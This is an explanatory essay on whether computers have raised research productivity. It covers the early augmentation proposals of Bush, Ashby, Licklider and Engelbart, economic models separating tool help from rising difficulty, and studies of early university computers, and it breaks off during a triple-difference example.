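# Computers as aids to human thought, and the fall in research productivity

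## What does it mean to improve research by improving its tools?

Intelligence augmentation is the practice of giving people better tools, methods and training so that they can understand and solve more, without changing their brains. A slide rule, a good notation and a course in statistics all augment an engineer in this sense. Between the 1940s and the 1960s a handful of Americans, including Vannevar Bush, J.C.R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart, proposed doing this deliberately, mainly with machines. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) sought to improve the whole system of a person and the tools, concepts and methods that person uses. Building better machines was among the problems these people hoped to make easier.

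*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by the economist Nordhaus, estimates that computer performance has improved between 1.7 trillion-fold and 76 trillion-fold over hand calculation, depending on the standard of comparison. Very little of that gain came before the Second World War. An earlier draft, *The Progress of Computing* (2001), estimates that computer power grew by an average of 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001, which compounds to roughly 400 billion-fold.

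Over much of the same period, the United States got less and less economic growth from each researcher. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates that this yield fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s, the decades in which computers moved from machine rooms to desks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that each of us has 100 million times more transistors on the desktop than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. The published version of that essay, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), notes that American income per person has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Many of these innovations automated parts of research, and apparently none of them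 changed the long-run rate.

Computers may have done little for research, but that does not follow from these figures.

### Growth per researcher

Bloom and colleagues start from an identity:

**growth rate = research productivity × research effort**

The growth rate can be measured for a single technology. The number of transistors on a chip, for example, rose by about 35 percent a year for decades. For a whole economy, economists usually use the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output that labour and capital do not explain. If output rises by 3 percent in a year, and extra workers and machines account for 2 percentage points of that, total factor productivity has risen by 1 percent.

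Economists also call this quantity the residual, and Griliches (1998) recalls in *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint* that they were surprised early on by how much of economic growth ended up in it. Because it is a leftover, it reflects other things besides new ideas. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, cite an estimate that about half of the residual's growth in the United States from 1997 to 2015 came from market share moving towards firms with high markups.

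Research effort is research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. Dividing by the wage accounts for wages rising as an economy grows. Otherwise, a country with a constant number of researchers and constant growth would seem to be getting worse at research, only because it paid its researchers more each year. Research budgets also pay for equipment, so a laboratory that spends one researcher's salary on a computer has, by this measure, added one researcher. The computer raises measured productivity only if it brings more growth than the laboratory was already getting, on average, from the same amount of money.

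Economists calculate research productivity by dividing growth by research effort; they don't observe it directly. When growth is steady, as it roughly was for chips, research productivity is inversely proportional to effort. If it takes four times as many researchers to maintain the same 35 percent growth, productivity has fallen to a quarter of what it was.

The term "research productivity" can mislead in two ways. Growth here means percentage growth, so a crop yield that rises by the same number of bushels every year counts as slowing down. Some economists object to treating that pattern as evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, according to an essay in an OECD volume, and Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title for their paper. Research productivity is also different from the number of papers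 or patents per scientist, which can rise while research productivity falls. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) finds at least five measures of research productivity in the literature, and they do not rise and fall together.

### Tool help and difficulty

At least two quite different things go into the quotient. Tool help is how much more a researcher gets done with today's tools than with those of some starting year. Difficulty is how much more research effort the next equal percentage gain takes as a technology advances. With both set to 1 in the starting year,

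**research productivity = tool help ÷ difficulty**

An imaginary company has 100 researchers who improve a battery by 8 percent a year. Twenty years later, software lets each of them do twice the work, but the easy improvements are gone, and the next 8 percent takes four times as much work as before. Tool help has risen by a factor of 2 and difficulty by a factor of 4, so research productivity has halved. The 100 researchers now deliver 4 percent a year, and the company needs 200 to get back to 8 percent. Without the software, 100 researchers would deliver 2 percent and the company would need 400, so the software saves it from needing another 200 researchers even though research productivity has fallen by half.

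The eightfold American fall has the same ambiguity. If new tools did nothing for researchers after the 1960s, difficulty rose eightfold. If tools made researchers three times as effective, difficulty rose 24-fold, and if ten times, 80-fold. All of these histories produce the same ratio, so a falling ratio alone cannot show whether computers failed or succeeded. The claim that the tools helped enormously but the problems got harder even faster fits any decline, so it needs separate evidence about the tools, such as a comparison of scientists who got computers with similar scientists who did not.

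Bloom and colleagues make a related point about help from outside a field. If an advance in a distant branch of materials science leads to a better chip, it raises the chip industry's measured research productivity. The decline they find is therefore what remains after all such help has been counted.

Growth theory mostly does not separate how much past discoveries help researchers from how much they make new ideas harder to find. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) sets out a model in which a single parameter covers both effects. The American data suggest that, on net, past discoveries have made new ideas harder to find, but they do not show how large each effect was.

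Growiec and colleagues try to separate the contribution of equipment from research productivity by adding equipment, or research capital, to the identity as its own input. It covers everything from researchers' computing facilities to the Large Hadron Collider. In their American data from 1968 to 2019, the stock of research capital grew by about 3.4 percent a year and the number of researchers by 2.1 percent. They find that equipment and people are complements, meaning that plenty of one only partly makes up for a shortage of the other. Once equipment is included, the remaining productivity fluctuates around a constant average instead of falling. They conclude that finding ideas takes ever more sophisticated equipment, and that this equipment has been scarce.

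This is probably the most direct attempt at the split, but it uses a different measure of output. Its main estimates count patent applications, and the paper acknowledges that firms may have become more willing to patent, though it reports broadly similar results with other measures. The split also moves the difficulty more than it removes it, because an idea that takes a bigger telescope to find is, in the sense used here, a harder idea.

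The split is a simplification. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues that researchers still produce valuable innovations at historical rates, but markets have become worse at turning them into productivity. If so, part of the apparent difficulty of research arises outside laboratories.

How much a computer helps a researcher is also different from how powerful the computer is. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats a job as a bundle of tasks, and in its model a better computer raises productivity only in the tasks that computers perform. A scientist whose simulations run a million times faster still has to decide what to simulate. Nordhaus's estimates, which run into the trillions, therefore measure the improvement in computing, and the scientist's productivity could have risen by a factor of 2, 10 or some other number.

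### One-time gains and feedback

A good tool also affects how difficult later research is, because faster research reaches the hard problems sooner. Bloom and colleagues suggest that something like this happened in semiconductors, where research productivity may have dropped so steeply because the industry pushed so hard for progress.

A second imaginary case shows what this does to growth. A team of fixed size adds 10 units a year to a technology that starts at level 100. Growth is 10 percent at level 100 but only 5 percent at level 200, so difficulty doubles each time the technology doubles. Now suppose that, at level 100, the team gets a tool that permanently doubles its output but never improves. Growth rises to 20 percent. After fifteen years, the technology is at 400 instead of 250, but growth has fallen to 5 percent. After ninety years, the technology is at 1,900 with the tool and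 1,000 without it, and the growth rates are 1.1 and 1.0 percent.

This is a one-time gain. Over ninety years of daily use, the tool has nearly doubled what the team achieved but has barely changed the growth rate. Jones describes schooling in similar terms. If each year of education makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, giving all researchers twenty years of it raises the level of research by a fixed amount but doesn't keep raising it.

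Feedback is different in kind. It is the extent to which a better technology raises the rate of its own improvement. Suppose that the technology in the example is also the team's main tool, as computers are for people who design computers. Each doubling of the technology then multiplies the number of units the team can add in a year. How growth behaves depends on the size of that multiple:

| Each doubling of the technology multiplies the team's yearly output by | Growth at level 100 | Growth at level 200 | Growth at level 400 |
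|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no feedback) | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 7.5% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2.5 | 10% | 12.5% | 15.6% |

Difficulty doubles at every step in all four rows. Feedback of 1.5 helps, but growth still slows. The same team keeps getting faster only when the multiple exceeds 2. Economists state this condition with exponents, but it still compares how much a better tool speeds up the work with how much harder the next improvement is.

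Engelbart wanted feedback, so his strategy, which he called bootstrapping, was to have a team use the tools it built to build better ones. For most scientists, however, the computer has been a tool that other people improve. A biologist with a faster computer learns more about cells, but very little of that knowledge helps the chip industry improve computers. Such a scientist gets a long series of one-time gains, which can sustain growth for as long as they continue.

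Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) remark in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if "recursive self-improvement" means only that a technology contributes to its own improvement, it describes almost any technology in human history. They use a separate term, self-sustaining acceleration, for progress that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as labour or computing hardware. Fast progress is poor evidence of self-sustaining acceleration, because in the model presented in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), extra money, staff or baseline productivity can make progress much faster without changing whether each gain amplifies the next.

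### Why forecasters of AI care

The computing era is a recent case of people deliberately trying to get better at making improvements, and AI companies are now trying again. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), data from Anthropic suggest that its models have sped up coding, debugging and research, and the likely result is a loop in which AI systems help create more sophisticated successors.

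Both sides of the argument about where this leads cite the decline in research productivity. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) uses it to challenge forecasts of a transformation. On its reading of the evidence, research productivity may be halving about every 13 years, whereas the forecasters would expect it to double. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accepts the same finding and calculates that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would require research effort to grow to about 620 times the present human supply. That is a great deal for people, but perhaps less so for software that can be copied. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) expects AI research to get harder too, and calls AI's power to automate research the big unknown.

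Cunningham and colleagues calculate that an acceleration in AI research would sustain itself if each one-point gain on an index of AI capability made that research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the increase has been 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) holds the number of researchers and the stock of computing hardware fixed and finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49 percent of simulations. The largest source of uncertainty is how fast AI systems become able to do more research with the same hardware. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

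## What did the early plans to augment human intellect propose, and what became of them?

During the Second World War, Vannevar Bush directed the US Office of Scientific Research and Development, which coordinated the work of some six thousand scientists. In July 1945, *As We May Think* (Bush, 1945) suggested what they might do next. Bush complained that scientists were producing more research than they could use. Nobody had time to read what thousands of colleagues were finding, and the methods for locating an important paper dated from the age of sail. He cited Gregor Mendel, whose laws of genetics had no effect for a generation because his publication didn't reach the few people who could have built on them.

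This is one way research gets harder as it advances, since every new paper adds to what the next researcher has to search. Bush expected equipment to help, now that complicated devices had become cheap and reliable. Leibniz's calculating machine had taken more labour to build than it could save, and Charles Babbage's much larger one had cost too much to finish. By 1945 factories were making radio tubes by the hundred million, at thirty cents each.

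### The memex

Bush thought storing information would be easier than finding it. If microfilm could shrink a page a hundredfold in each direction, a library would take up a ten-thousandth of its former space, and a million books would fit into one end of a desk. But a library files each item in one place, under a class and a subclass, so a reader has to know the filing rules, work down through the classes to find an item, and start again from the top for the next one. Human memory works by association, with one idea calling up another, and Bush wanted a machine that did something similar.

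Vannevar Bush's memex was to be a desk with a keyboard, levers and slanting screens. It would hold its owner's books, journals, letters and notes on microfilm. The owner could display two documents side by side and press a key to link them permanently. After that, whenever one was on view, pressing a button would bring up the other. A series of these links formed a named trail, and any document could belong to many trails.

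Bush imagined a researcher studying why the Turkish short bow beat the English longbow in the Crusades. The researcher links an encyclopedia article to a passage in a history, adds a side trail through textbooks on elasticity, and inserts a page of his own analysis. Years later, when a friend brings up people's resistance to innovation, he finds the trail in seconds and copies it for the friend's memex. Bush foresaw a profession of "trail blazers" who would build such trails for a living, and students who would inherit a teacher's trails along with his conclusions.

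Bush separated creative thought from repetitive thought and proposed giving machines only the repetitive kind. He defined repetitive thought broadly, to include formal logic, rearranging equations, and any other thinking that follows an accepted procedure. The scientist would still choose the data and the method.

Bush also noticed an economic obstacle. Businesses needed adding machines, so manufacturers mass-produced them as soon as they could. Machines for advanced mathematics remained rare because few people needed them. By this reasoning, scientists get good tools cheaply when other people want the same tools. Nobody built a memex, and Bush admitted that he had ignored technical difficulties of all sorts. He also did not estimate how much it would speed up research.

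### Ashby's amplifier

In 1956 W. Ross Ashby, a mathematically inclined British psychiatrist, proposed a machine to amplify intelligence. TIME's Science column compared it to a bulldozer, whose engine amplifies the driver's muscle power.

Ashby reasoned that solving a problem means selecting an acceptable answer from a set of possible ones. A child looking for a ball in a field has to pick one of the few sensible search paths from all the paths available, and intelligence tests mostly score people on how well they make such choices. Intellectual power may therefore be a power of selection. Selection can be measured in bits. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so picking one card from a pack of 52 takes 5.7 bits.

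A person can do only a limited amount of selection, but can use it to build a machine that then selects for him. Suppose a water bath's temperature must be corrected 100 times a day, each time either up or down. Each correction takes one bit of selection, so a year's corrections take 36,500 bits. If designing a thermostat takes 1,000 bits, the thermostat does about 36 times as much selection in its first year as the designer did in making it.

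Ashby pointed out that, strictly speaking, this does not amplify anything. The extra selection comes from somewhere else, in this case from the water, whose temperature controls the thermostat. Similarly, a crane draws its lifting power from coal, not from its operator. But the distinction makes no practical difference to an operator with plenty of cheap coal, who can still lift a locomotive.

Genes cannot specify an adult's behaviour in detail. In Ashby's account, evolution dealt with this by producing brains that learn the rest from the environment, so an adult can cope with far more than the genes could have provided for. Ashby asked whether people could repeat this step deliberately, using their present abilities to build a regulator with much more than human capacity, which could then deal with the ills of society.

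For a machine that solves hard problems, the extra material could be random. TIME quotes Ashby's remark that a random sequence, if long enough, "will contain all the answers". The hard part is finding the right one, and Ashby used a calculation to show that this need not be hopeless. He imagined looking for one particular atom in the visible universe, which he put at a choice of one in about 10<sup>73</sup>. Testing a million atoms a second would take more centuries than he could write across a page. Asking which half of the universe the atom is in, then which half of that half, and so on, at one question a second, would take about four minutes.

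This only works if someone can test half the universe at once. A burglar can easily open a combination lock one dial at a time if it clicks when each dial is right, but he has to try the combinations one by one if it gives no sign until every dial is right. Ashby believed that most things in our world can be divided into parts that can be solved separately. When they can't, the search is so large that a faster machine for testing candidates helps very little.

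Ashby's machine would also have a different role from the memex, which helps its owner with documents but leaves the thinking to them. The user of his amplifier would state what counts as a solution, and the machine would find one.

### Licklider's working day

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider (1960) proposed something between tools that merely extend a person and machines that replace him. He took the name from biology. The fig tree depends on one species of insect for pollination, the insect's larvae feed inside the tree, and neither can reproduce without the other. Licklider hoped that people and computers would become partners about as close as the tree and the insect.

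His evidence that scientists needed such a partner was a study with one subject, himself. Factories had long run time-and-motion studies of manual work, but he could find nothing similar for scientific or technical thinking, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did in the hours he regarded as work. Keeping the record soon threatened to become his main activity, so he cut it back.

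He concluded that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, make a decision or learn something he needed to know. He spent hours plotting graphs, or telling an assistant how to plot them, and once he had the graphs he saw the answer immediately. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise, but no two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. He spent several hours calculating to put the results into a common form, and then learned what he wanted to know in a few seconds.

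This is weak evidence. Licklider was both the only subject and the observer, and he went on to use the result to argue for better computers. He published no breakdown of his hours and himself called the sampling inadequate. He hoped his pattern was not typical but feared that it was. The categories are also less distinct than the percentage suggests. Someone who reconciles six definitions of the same ratio may well learn something about the experiments, but Licklider would have counted that time as preparation.

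Still, the figure is useful as an order of magnitude, and it limits the possible gain from automating preparation alone, since a machine that did all of it instantly would have made him less than seven times faster. He also wrote, in a passage that gets less attention, that his choice of what to attempt depended to an embarrassing extent on whether the clerical work was feasible, not on whether he was intellectually capable of it. If that was common, part of the benefit of computers would come from studies that nobody would otherwise have started, and that part would not show up in a log of time spent on existing work.

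### A partner for thinking

The computers of 1960 could do the plotting and calculating, but not during a train of thought. Licklider illustrated this with a general who tries to direct a battle by computer and gets his results only after the battle is over. He formulates the problem one day and spends the next with a programmer. The following week, the machine takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it, then prints a 20-foot sheet of numbers that only suggest a tactic needing further simulation.

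Scientists had a similar difficulty. To use a computer of that kind, they had to foresee every step before they started, but many problems only become clear after someone has tried a few wrong answers. Licklider wanted computers to help formulate problems as well as solve them.

In the partnership he had in mind, people would set goals, think up hypotheses, judge results and handle the very unlikely cases. The computer would turn a hypothesis into a model, test it against data, run simulations, draw graphs and look things up. It would also have a secondary role in evaluating and pattern-matching. This division of work follows Bush's distinction between creative and repetitive thought fairly closely, but adds a faster exchange, which would let a person try something, see the result and change his mind within one sitting.

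None of the necessary equipment was ready. A large computer cost too much to sit idle while one person thought, so many users would have to share it. Computers also needed every step spelled out, though people prefer to give instructions as goals. And on most machines, users had nothing better than an electric typewriter for communicating with the computer. Licklider expected that within 10 or 15 years there would be "thinking centers" that combined a library with a shared computer, with communication lines connecting the centers to one another and to their users.

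He was too optimistic about speech recognition. He reported that several laboratories would gladly undertake to build a recogniser for about 2,000 words within five years, but it took far longer. He was optimistic because computers were helping researchers improve computers. Two or three years before, experts had expected to wait ten or fifteen years while knowledge of acoustics and language slowly accumulated. Researchers had since begun using computers to analyse speech, and had cut their forecasts to about five years. The computers did help, but the forecasters had underestimated the difficulty of the problem.

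Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most of the tasks people then thought only humans could do, and he was willing to concede the distant future to machines alone. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do little military thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he said the fifteen might be ten or 500. He expected those years to be intellectually the most creative in human history.

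### A person as a system

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, knew all three of these proposals. In May 1962, he asked Bush for permission to quote his 1945 article at length (Engelbart, 1962, *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness*). He later credited Licklider with the clearest general case for using the modern computer in this way (Engelbart, 1963, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*). He had at first rejected Ashby's term, intelligence amplification, but later accepted it in a limited sense. The tools would not make the person cleverer, but the person and the tools together would show more intelligence than the person could alone.

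He started from the fact that everyone is augmented already. A person who grew up without cars, libraries or telephones has the same brain and hands as anyone else, but cannot drive through traffic or request a book until somebody teaches him. Engelbart sorted what such a person lacks into four classes:

- artefacts, meaning physical objects, from pencils to computers;
- language, which covers the concepts a person divides the world into as well as the words and symbols for them;
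- methodology, meaning the procedures and strategies a person uses to reach a goal;
- training, which brings skill with the other three up to the point where they are of practical use.

Engelbart abbreviated the whole system as H-LAM/T, for a human using language, artefacts and methodology in which he is trained. Bush and Licklider had mostly written about the artefacts. He argued that all the parts could be redesigned, and that the value of changing one depends on the others. A computer that displays diagrams is little use to somebody who has no notation for diagrams and has never practised drawing them.

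These parts work by breaking large problems into small steps. Writing a memo, for example, involves planning it, working out the content, composing the text, producing a clean copy and distributing it. Each of these steps contains smaller ones, down to single pencil strokes, and writing the memo is itself one step in calling a meeting or changing a policy. Somebody also has to decide what to do next and keep track of the steps. Engelbart thought that this supervision used up a good deal of a person's limited capacity, and he expected significant gains even from a computer that helped with nothing else.

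Because many tasks share the same small steps, improving one step can improve many tasks. Engelbart's example was a hypothetical typewriter that printed invisible codes along with the letters and came with a stylus. When the writer ran the stylus over a line of old text, the machine typed the line again. The device only copied text, and Engelbart traced what might follow from that.

Copying a passage now takes almost no effort, so the writer can assemble a new draft from pieces of old ones. Rearranging is also easy, so the first draft can be a disorderly outpouring that the writer sorts out afterwards. When notes are easy to update, the writer can keep special files that feed every piece of current work, and use them to manage more complicated procedures than before. These procedures can in turn change simpler ones. Numbering every paragraph is a nuisance on paper, but it becomes worthwhile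 once a writer has files from which to call up paragraphs by number. People who write on computers will recognise the first few of these changes, which reached them about two decades later.

Engelbart went further and suggested that the means people have for handling symbols affect their language and thinking. People who had no way of writing numbers down could not have imagined long division. He conjectured that a computer, which can store, move and transform symbols in front of its user, might lead to concepts that were just as hard to foresee.

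He complained that people who thought about computers as aids usually pictured a "one-pass" improvement, in which the machine does a task faster and nothing else improves. He had in mind a cycle in which better handling of symbols leads to better concepts, which then let a person organise more powerful ways of handling symbols.

The gains from a cycle like this can shrink from round to round instead of growing. If each round brings half as much improvement as the one before, the total never reaches twice the first gain. Engelbart gave reasons to expect several rounds, and he argued that dozens of disciplines could keep contributing improvements until all of them stalled. He thought a concerted effort might improve thinking as much as travel had improved since the days of the horse and the sailing boat. But he had no estimate of how much each round would add. He described his framework as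 tentative and called for research to test it and measure the gains, "if any".

### Tools for the people who make the tools

Engelbart recommended that the research programme begin with computer programmers, for practical reasons. A programmer can work on realistic problems alone, and his material has exact rules, so it is easier for a computer to help with. Because a program either works or doesn't, it is also easier to tell whether a programmer has succeeded than whether an architect or a diplomat has.

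The reason he valued most was that the researchers would be programmers too, which made bootstrapping possible. He proposed a team of four to six people whose job would be to develop whatever made them more effective at that same job. They would begin with simple text editing and work up to more advanced tools. He told them to build the early tools quickly and roughly, because ideas that looked sound at the start might turn out to be obsolete once they had learned more.

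He also advised the team to take the quickest gains first and use them to pursue the next. That is sensible, but each later gain is then likely to take more work than the last. The plan did not establish that the team's abilities would grow as fast as the work required.

Measuring the team's progress could have helped to settle this. Engelbart had recently favoured controlled experiments with trained subjects and careful records, but by October 1962 he had changed his mind, partly because he now expected so much from feedback. He argued that if the team was making progress, it would noticeably write programs faster, and understand and repair other people's programs more quickly, so sophisticated measurements would be unnecessary. If no gains were obvious after a year or so, he thought the team should then take a more scientific approach.

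This was a defensible choice for a small team in a hurry, because it saved effort and a very large gain would have been hard to miss. But "obviously better" covers both a 30 percent improvement and a tenfold one, and people who have spent years building a tool tend to judge it favorably. Engelbart had even described a fair test, in which programmers would build a program to a given specification with the new tools and without them.

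In later decades Engelbart generalised the strategy by dividing the work of any organisation into A, B and C activities. A is doing the job, B is improving how the organisation does the job, and C is improving how it makes improvements. In a hospital, A is treating patients, B is introducing a better system of patient records, and C is learning how to choose, test and introduce such systems more quickly. Engelbart thought that most organisations neglected C, although a gain there would carry over into every later improvement. He also thought that organisations with different jobs could share the cost of C work, since they all face much the same problems in improving themselves.

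### The laboratory

Engelbart got his laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute. His programme there had begun in 1959 and grew during the 1960s with money from the Air Force, NASA and ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. Licklider, who took charge of ARPA's computing office in 1962, was one of the programme's early backers.

*Human Intellect Augmentation Techniques* (Engelbart, 1969), a report to NASA, described how bootstrapping worked in practice. The staff were both the researchers and the experimental subjects. They aimed to do all their daily work on the computer, including plans, designs, programs, memos and scratch notes. They also used the system to write and produce the report, except for its diagrams and photographs.

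The clearest example is a programming tool called COPE, which the group finished in early 1966. It let programmers write, run and correct programs at a screen. The group then translated COPE's own code into the form that COPE worked on, and from then on used COPE to correct and extend it. They also wrote special programming languages for describing how the system should respond to its users, which let them change those responses quickly. Another program helped them write the translators for these languages.

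Equipment held the group back. For the first part of the project, everyone shared a computer with a single screen, which Engelbart called unsatisfactory. More money from ARPA paid for a machine that could serve twelve work stations, each with a television monitor, a keyboard, a mouse for pointing at things on the screen, and a five-key pad that a practised user could type on with one hand. Planning and building this system was the group's main activity for the last 18 months of the project, and the system was only just coming into operation when Engelbart wrote the report.

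The full experiment, in which a whole team would spend its working days using tools it had built, had barely started by the end of the 1960s. Until then, much of the team's effort had gone into making the experiment possible. Engelbart acknowledged that the system was also specialised, since it reflected the needs of people who design computer systems. He expected parts of it to help other groups build systems for other professions.

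According to its summary, the 1969 report's results chapter discusses what intensive use suggested about the possibilities for augmentation. The summary and abstract list equipment, programs and ideas for future research, but give no figure for how much faster or better the staff worked. Those are real achievements, and a team of this size might not have managed them with ordinary tools, but we can't tell from a list of products how much was due to the tools rather than to the staff's talent or the size of the budget. The lack of a comparison also made possible a dispute in 2008 over why the group did not get ahead of everyone else.

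### What spread and what did not

On 9 December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated the system at a computer conference in San Francisco, in what people later called "the mother of all demos". For about ninety minutes he sat at a console on stage while a projector displayed his screen. He edited text, rearranged lists, jumped between linked documents and pointed with the mouse. Colleagues at the laboratory, about thirty miles away, appeared on the same screen by video and worked with him on a shared document.

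The laboratory declined over the next decade. Several of its members left for Xerox's new research centre in Palo Alto, among them Bill English, who had built the first mouse. Many of the younger computer scientists there wanted a small computer for each person, while Engelbart still wanted a powerful shared system for teams. ARPA's support dwindled and ended. In the late 1970s, after the team had scattered, the Stanford Research Institute sold the system to Tymshare, which rented out computer time.

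Many of the tools became widely used without it. Xerox built the mouse into its experimental Alto computer in 1973, and Apple brought it to a mass market with the Macintosh in 1984. Linked documents, which Ted Nelson had been developing independently under the name hypertext, came into everyday use with the World Wide Web in the 1990s. Office workers now routinely edit documents with distant colleagues whom they can see on the same screen.

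Training fared worse. Engelbart had expected people to put effort into learning a powerful system, as they do with a musical instrument. The five-key pad, for example, required users to memorise a different combination of fingers for each letter. Companies that sold computers to the public had to please customers on the first day, so they kept the mouse and dropped the pad. A buyer who learns only what he can in an afternoon has the artefact, but not much of the training that was supposed to go with it.

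New working methods also mostly came after the machines arrived, and each office worked them out for itself. In 1962, Engelbart had predicted that this would happen if nobody intervened. New equipment would enter the market slowly and differ little from the old, people would change their habits a bit at a time, and those changes would only gradually create demand for anything more radical. He hoped that research on the whole system would bring considerably faster progress, but hardly anybody funded that research, so the idea remains largely untested.

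Organised bootstrapping spread least. Programmers everywhere use programs to write programs, but few institutions set up a permanent group to improve how they improve. Engelbart founded an institute in the late 1980s to persuade more of them to do so, and he kept trying until late in his life. By then he was winning prizes, mostly for his technology, but *Historic Firsts*, a page on the website devoted to his work, says that technology was never the main focus of his research.

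## What did computers do for the scientists who got them?

While Engelbart's group built tools for itself, most American scientists who used a computer in the 1950s and 1960s shared one large machine with the rest of their university. They handed in a stack of punched cards and came back for the results later, often the next day, an arrangement Licklider complained about. But by Nordhaus's figures, computers did about 100,000 times as many calculations per second in 1970 as in 1945. Historians have used case studies to ask how much science benefited, and economists have more recently tried to measure this by counting papers.

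### What scientists already calculated

Borrelli and Durnová (2025), in *Computing Cultures*, report that the historian Jon Agar concluded in 2006 that computers had made less difference than people usually assume, because the settings they entered largely shaped how people used the machines. They add that most historians who have looked into the question share his doubts about a "computer revolution". Savage Minds' *Personal computing ordinariness and materiality* (2014), a post on an anthropology blog, argues more specifically that researchers from physics to sociology generally computerised only methods they had already set up as computation.

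X-ray crystallography is a good example. A crystal scatters a beam of X-rays into a pattern of spots. Each spot corresponds to a wave, and adding up all the waves at one point gives the density of electrons there. Crystallographers repeat the sum for every point on a map, which shows where the atoms are. With 400 spots and 10,000 points, that makes 4 million terms. Before computers, crystallographers did such work largely by hand, with simple electromechanical aids (Johnson, *One Man in a Barn*).

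The computer scientist John Bennett and the crystallographer John Kendrew moved these sums to an electronic machine. Garrison, Morton and Norman's *KENDREW, Sir John Cowdery* lists Bennett and Kendrew's report of 1951–52 as the first journal paper to apply an electronic computer to computational biology. The mathematics was the same as before, but the computer could do it on a larger scale. People working by hand could manage it only for small molecules. In 1958 Kendrew used the EDSAC computer at Cambridge to work out the structure of myoglobin, the first protein that anyone had seen in three dimensions.

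Other early uses came closer to simply replacing manual work. For the *Atlas of the British Flora* (1962), the botanists F.H. Perring and S.M. Walters wanted to show where each British plant grew. According to the Computer History Museum's page on the atlas, the project recorded the species in each ten-kilometre square on punched cards, and machines then printed the records as dots on maps. A draughtsman could have done the same by hand, given enough time. The equipment had been developed for offices, which supports Bush's observation that scientists get good tools cheaply when businesses want them too.

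The National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, describe the earliest benefits as more quantitative than qualitative, with computers doing bigger calculations faster, more reliably and perhaps more cheaply. *The Roots of Bioinformatics* similarly says that computers in biology mainly automated statistical methods that biologists already had. The historian Hallam Stevens disagrees. In a passage quoted in *All biology is computational biology*, he writes that computers brought entirely new tools and questions, and that biology adapted itself to the computer. They probably disagree partly because they are describing different periods, since the shared gene databases that now organise much of biology had no close equivalent in 1950.

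Weather forecasting falls in between. Lewis Fry Richardson published a full method for calculating the weather in 1922, but nobody could do the arithmetic by hand at a useful scale. Jule Charney and his colleagues made the first successful numerical forecast in 1950, on the ENIAC. Chemistry was in a similar position. In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac remarked that quantum mechanics supplied the laws of chemistry but the equations were too complicated to solve. Both fields needed computers to make progress on these calculations, but the method or the theory had already existed for two decades or more.

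### Computers reach the campuses

Historians' cases don't show how common this was or how much it helped. Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026), in *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, compare scientists who had a computer with similar scientists who did not have one yet, which gives evidence that the ratio of growth to research effort cannot. They used old surveys of computing centres to work out when 184 American universities installed about 2,200 computers. The first universities got theirs in 1951, and by 1969 all 184 had at least one.

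Luck and money largely determined when a university got a computer. A UNIVAC I cost $1.5 million in 1951, or about $15 million in 2025 dollars. New York University got one in November 1952 through a joint venture with the Atomic Energy Commission. The University of Chicago got the same model in May 1958, when the manufacturer donated it. Borrowing time on another campus's computer was a poor substitute. Researchers at Oregon State could send work to a computer at UCLA, but several travelled to Los Angeles to correct their programs.

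Authors at the time usually mentioned using a computer, so Aldighieri and Malpassi could find their papers by searching for phrases such as "digital computer". Such papers began to appear as soon as a university got a computer. Ten years later, the average university was publishing about 25 more such papers a year, roughly a tenth of its output.

The fields that took up computers were mostly those that had already done a lot of arithmetic. For each field, Aldighieri and Malpassi measured the share of papers from 1940 to 1944 that mentioned hand or mechanical calculation. This share accounts for 72 percent of the variation between fields in how often papers mentioned computers twenty years later, which is good support for the claim on the anthropology blog. Across 252 narrower subfields, it accounts for only 36 percent, so there could be many exceptions.

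The benefit is harder to measure, because the scientists who used computers were unusual. They published four times as many papers as those who did not, but this is weak evidence that computers helped, since a single paper mentioning computers was enough to class its author as a user, and prolific authors had more chances to write one. Users were also ahead before their universities had a computer. A fairer comparison is between papers by the same author. Those that mentioned computers received about 20 percent more citations than the author's other work, after allowing for year, university and topic, and were nearly 50 percent more likely to rank among the top 1 percent. Even this comparison could mislead, because scientists may have saved scarce computer time for their most promising ideas.

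### Three comparisons at once

To get closer to cause and effect, Aldighieri and Malpassi used a triple-difference design. In a hypothetical example, one university has a new computer and another is still waiting for one. Over the next decade, output at the university with the computer grows by 50 percent in calculation-heavy subjects and 30 percent in other subjects, a gap of 20 percentage points. At the other university, the figures are 35 and 30 percent, a gap of 5 points. The estimated effect of the computer is the difference between the two gaps, or 15 points.

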